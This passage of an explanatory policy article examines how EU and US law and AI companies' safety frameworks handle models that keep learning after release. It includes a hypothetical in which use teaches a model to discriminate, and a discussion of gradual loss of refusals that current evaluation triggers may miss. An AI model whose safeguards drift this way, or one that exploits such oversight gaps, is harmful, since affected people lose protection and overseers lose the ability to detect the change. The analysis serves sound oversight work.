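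If the retailer became the provider, the Digital Omnibus would require the vendor to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give the retailer access for testing. The retailer would still have to understand what it received. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, sees this as the deeper problem with learning in use. AI companies now create a model's abilities and safeguards and know the most about them, so regulators have an obvious party to hold responsible. If ordinary use can change a model permanently, some control over those abilities and safeguards passes to people who don't know how to test for the results.

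In his example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent who uses the adapted tool then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but was the least able to foresee or detect it. The developer had the expertise, but its own model was sound. The software company is in between, and might be the best choice if it decided how the tool would learn.

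Wilf-Townsend does not settle who should pay, and he stresses the uncertainty. Continual learning may prove harmless, perhaps little more than better memory, or it may never arrive in general-purpose models. He argues that lawmakers shouldn't rely on it never arriving. Much would also depend on where the learning happens. A company that hosts every customer's version can test them all, though testing could intrude on customers' privacy. If a version learns on a customer's own computer, the company may never see it.

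The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly covers runtime changes, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

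When a manufacturer hosts the system, the directive should cover harmful behaviour caused by a memory note as well as by new weights. It also applies to some earlier products. Its recitals treat a substantial modification through continuous learning as putting a new product on the market, so a system sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if later learning changes it substantially.

The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination by itself, so the insurance agent's clients would need to rely on other laws. It also would not help the payments company recover money it lost to an impostor. It does give companies a reason to keep records, because a court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

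### United States law and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The statute does not define that phrase. Each developer with annual revenue above $500 million writes its own test for when a model has changed enough to qualify, and must explain the test in its published safety framework, where outsiders can criticise it.

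Wednesday's update might require a report under this law, depending on the developer's test. Monday's note and Tuesday's adapter almost certainly would not, because a recruitment vendor doesn't train models of that size. The developer doesn't have to publish each update or keep the means to undo it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those reports could reveal a harmful update after the fact.

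The law does account for learning in one respect. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so a model can cross it after release. A developer that had already used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would reach the threshold in a little under two years if it ran five-hour training rounds back to back, each using 3 × 10²¹ operations.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, and it seems to leave developers much the same discretion.

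Three federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would do little to govern what a model learns after release unless the changed model also needed approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These two measures look better suited to runtime changes, since on-site evaluators could monitor a model between releases and developers would be liable regardless of when the model learned the harmful behavior. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on runtime changes would depend largely on the regulator's choices.

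### What triggers a new evaluation inside companies

AI companies' safety frameworks could cover runtime change sooner than legislation, since a company can revise its framework whenever it likes. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, reports that these frameworks have so far concentrated on the period before release. It warns that continual learning could make checks before release less effective.

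Most triggers for a new evaluation depend on gains in capability. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied to updated deployments that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold, including minor updates with unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required another assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, for example, put more weight on periodic risk reports.

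Learning in use could meet any of these conditions, and Anthropic's six-month rule came closest to limiting accumulated change. But a model updated as often as Cursor's Composer, which gets new weights about every five hours, would go through nearly 900 updates in that time.

A bigger gap is that a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for example by refusing fewer dangerous requests. OpenAI's framework partly covered this, because it also applied when deployment conditions changed so much that an earlier safety report no longer held. It is unclear whether a slow loss of refusals would count, and someone would first have to measure it. A company could close the gap by adding a drift bound on refusals of dangerous requests.

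These frameworks also cover little of what customers' systems learn. The developer of the recruitment tool's underlying model would not normally see Monday's note or test Tuesday's adapter. Goemans and colleagues suggest adding rules for the systems that companies build on top of models, and for the organisations that provide them. Wilf-Townsend doubts that rules for organisations would solve the problem, because they focus on a developer's conduct while creating a model, and with learning in use, important changes happen later. That objection is weaker when the developer runs the learning itself, as Cursor does, because the training loop is then part of the developer's conduct.

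The table shows how each set of rules stood on 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | Requires | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | New assessment after a substantial modification; logs for at least six months; monitoring; control of feedback loops | Learning within limits the provider planned and assessed | Whether a memory entry counts; how broad a plan can be; whether learning changes a "design" |
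| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Up-to-date documentation; risk assessment for the most capable models | Updates by the original developer as part of the same model; small modifications by others without new model duties | Safety losses from updates that use little computing power |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products sold after 9 December 2026) | Compensation for injury and some private losses; disclosure of evidence in court | Any form of learning, at the manufacturer's risk | Discrimination and purely financial loss, which fall to other laws |
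| California's SB 53 (in force) | A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports | Updates below the developer's own threshold for reporting | What "substantially modified" means; adapters and memory at smaller companies |
| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Similar transparency and incident reporting | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
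| Federal proposals (not law) | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Whether approval at release would extend to later changes |
| Company frameworks (voluntary, apart from what state law requires) | New evaluation after large gains in capability | Frequent small updates between evaluations | Gradual loss of refusals; what customers' systems learn |
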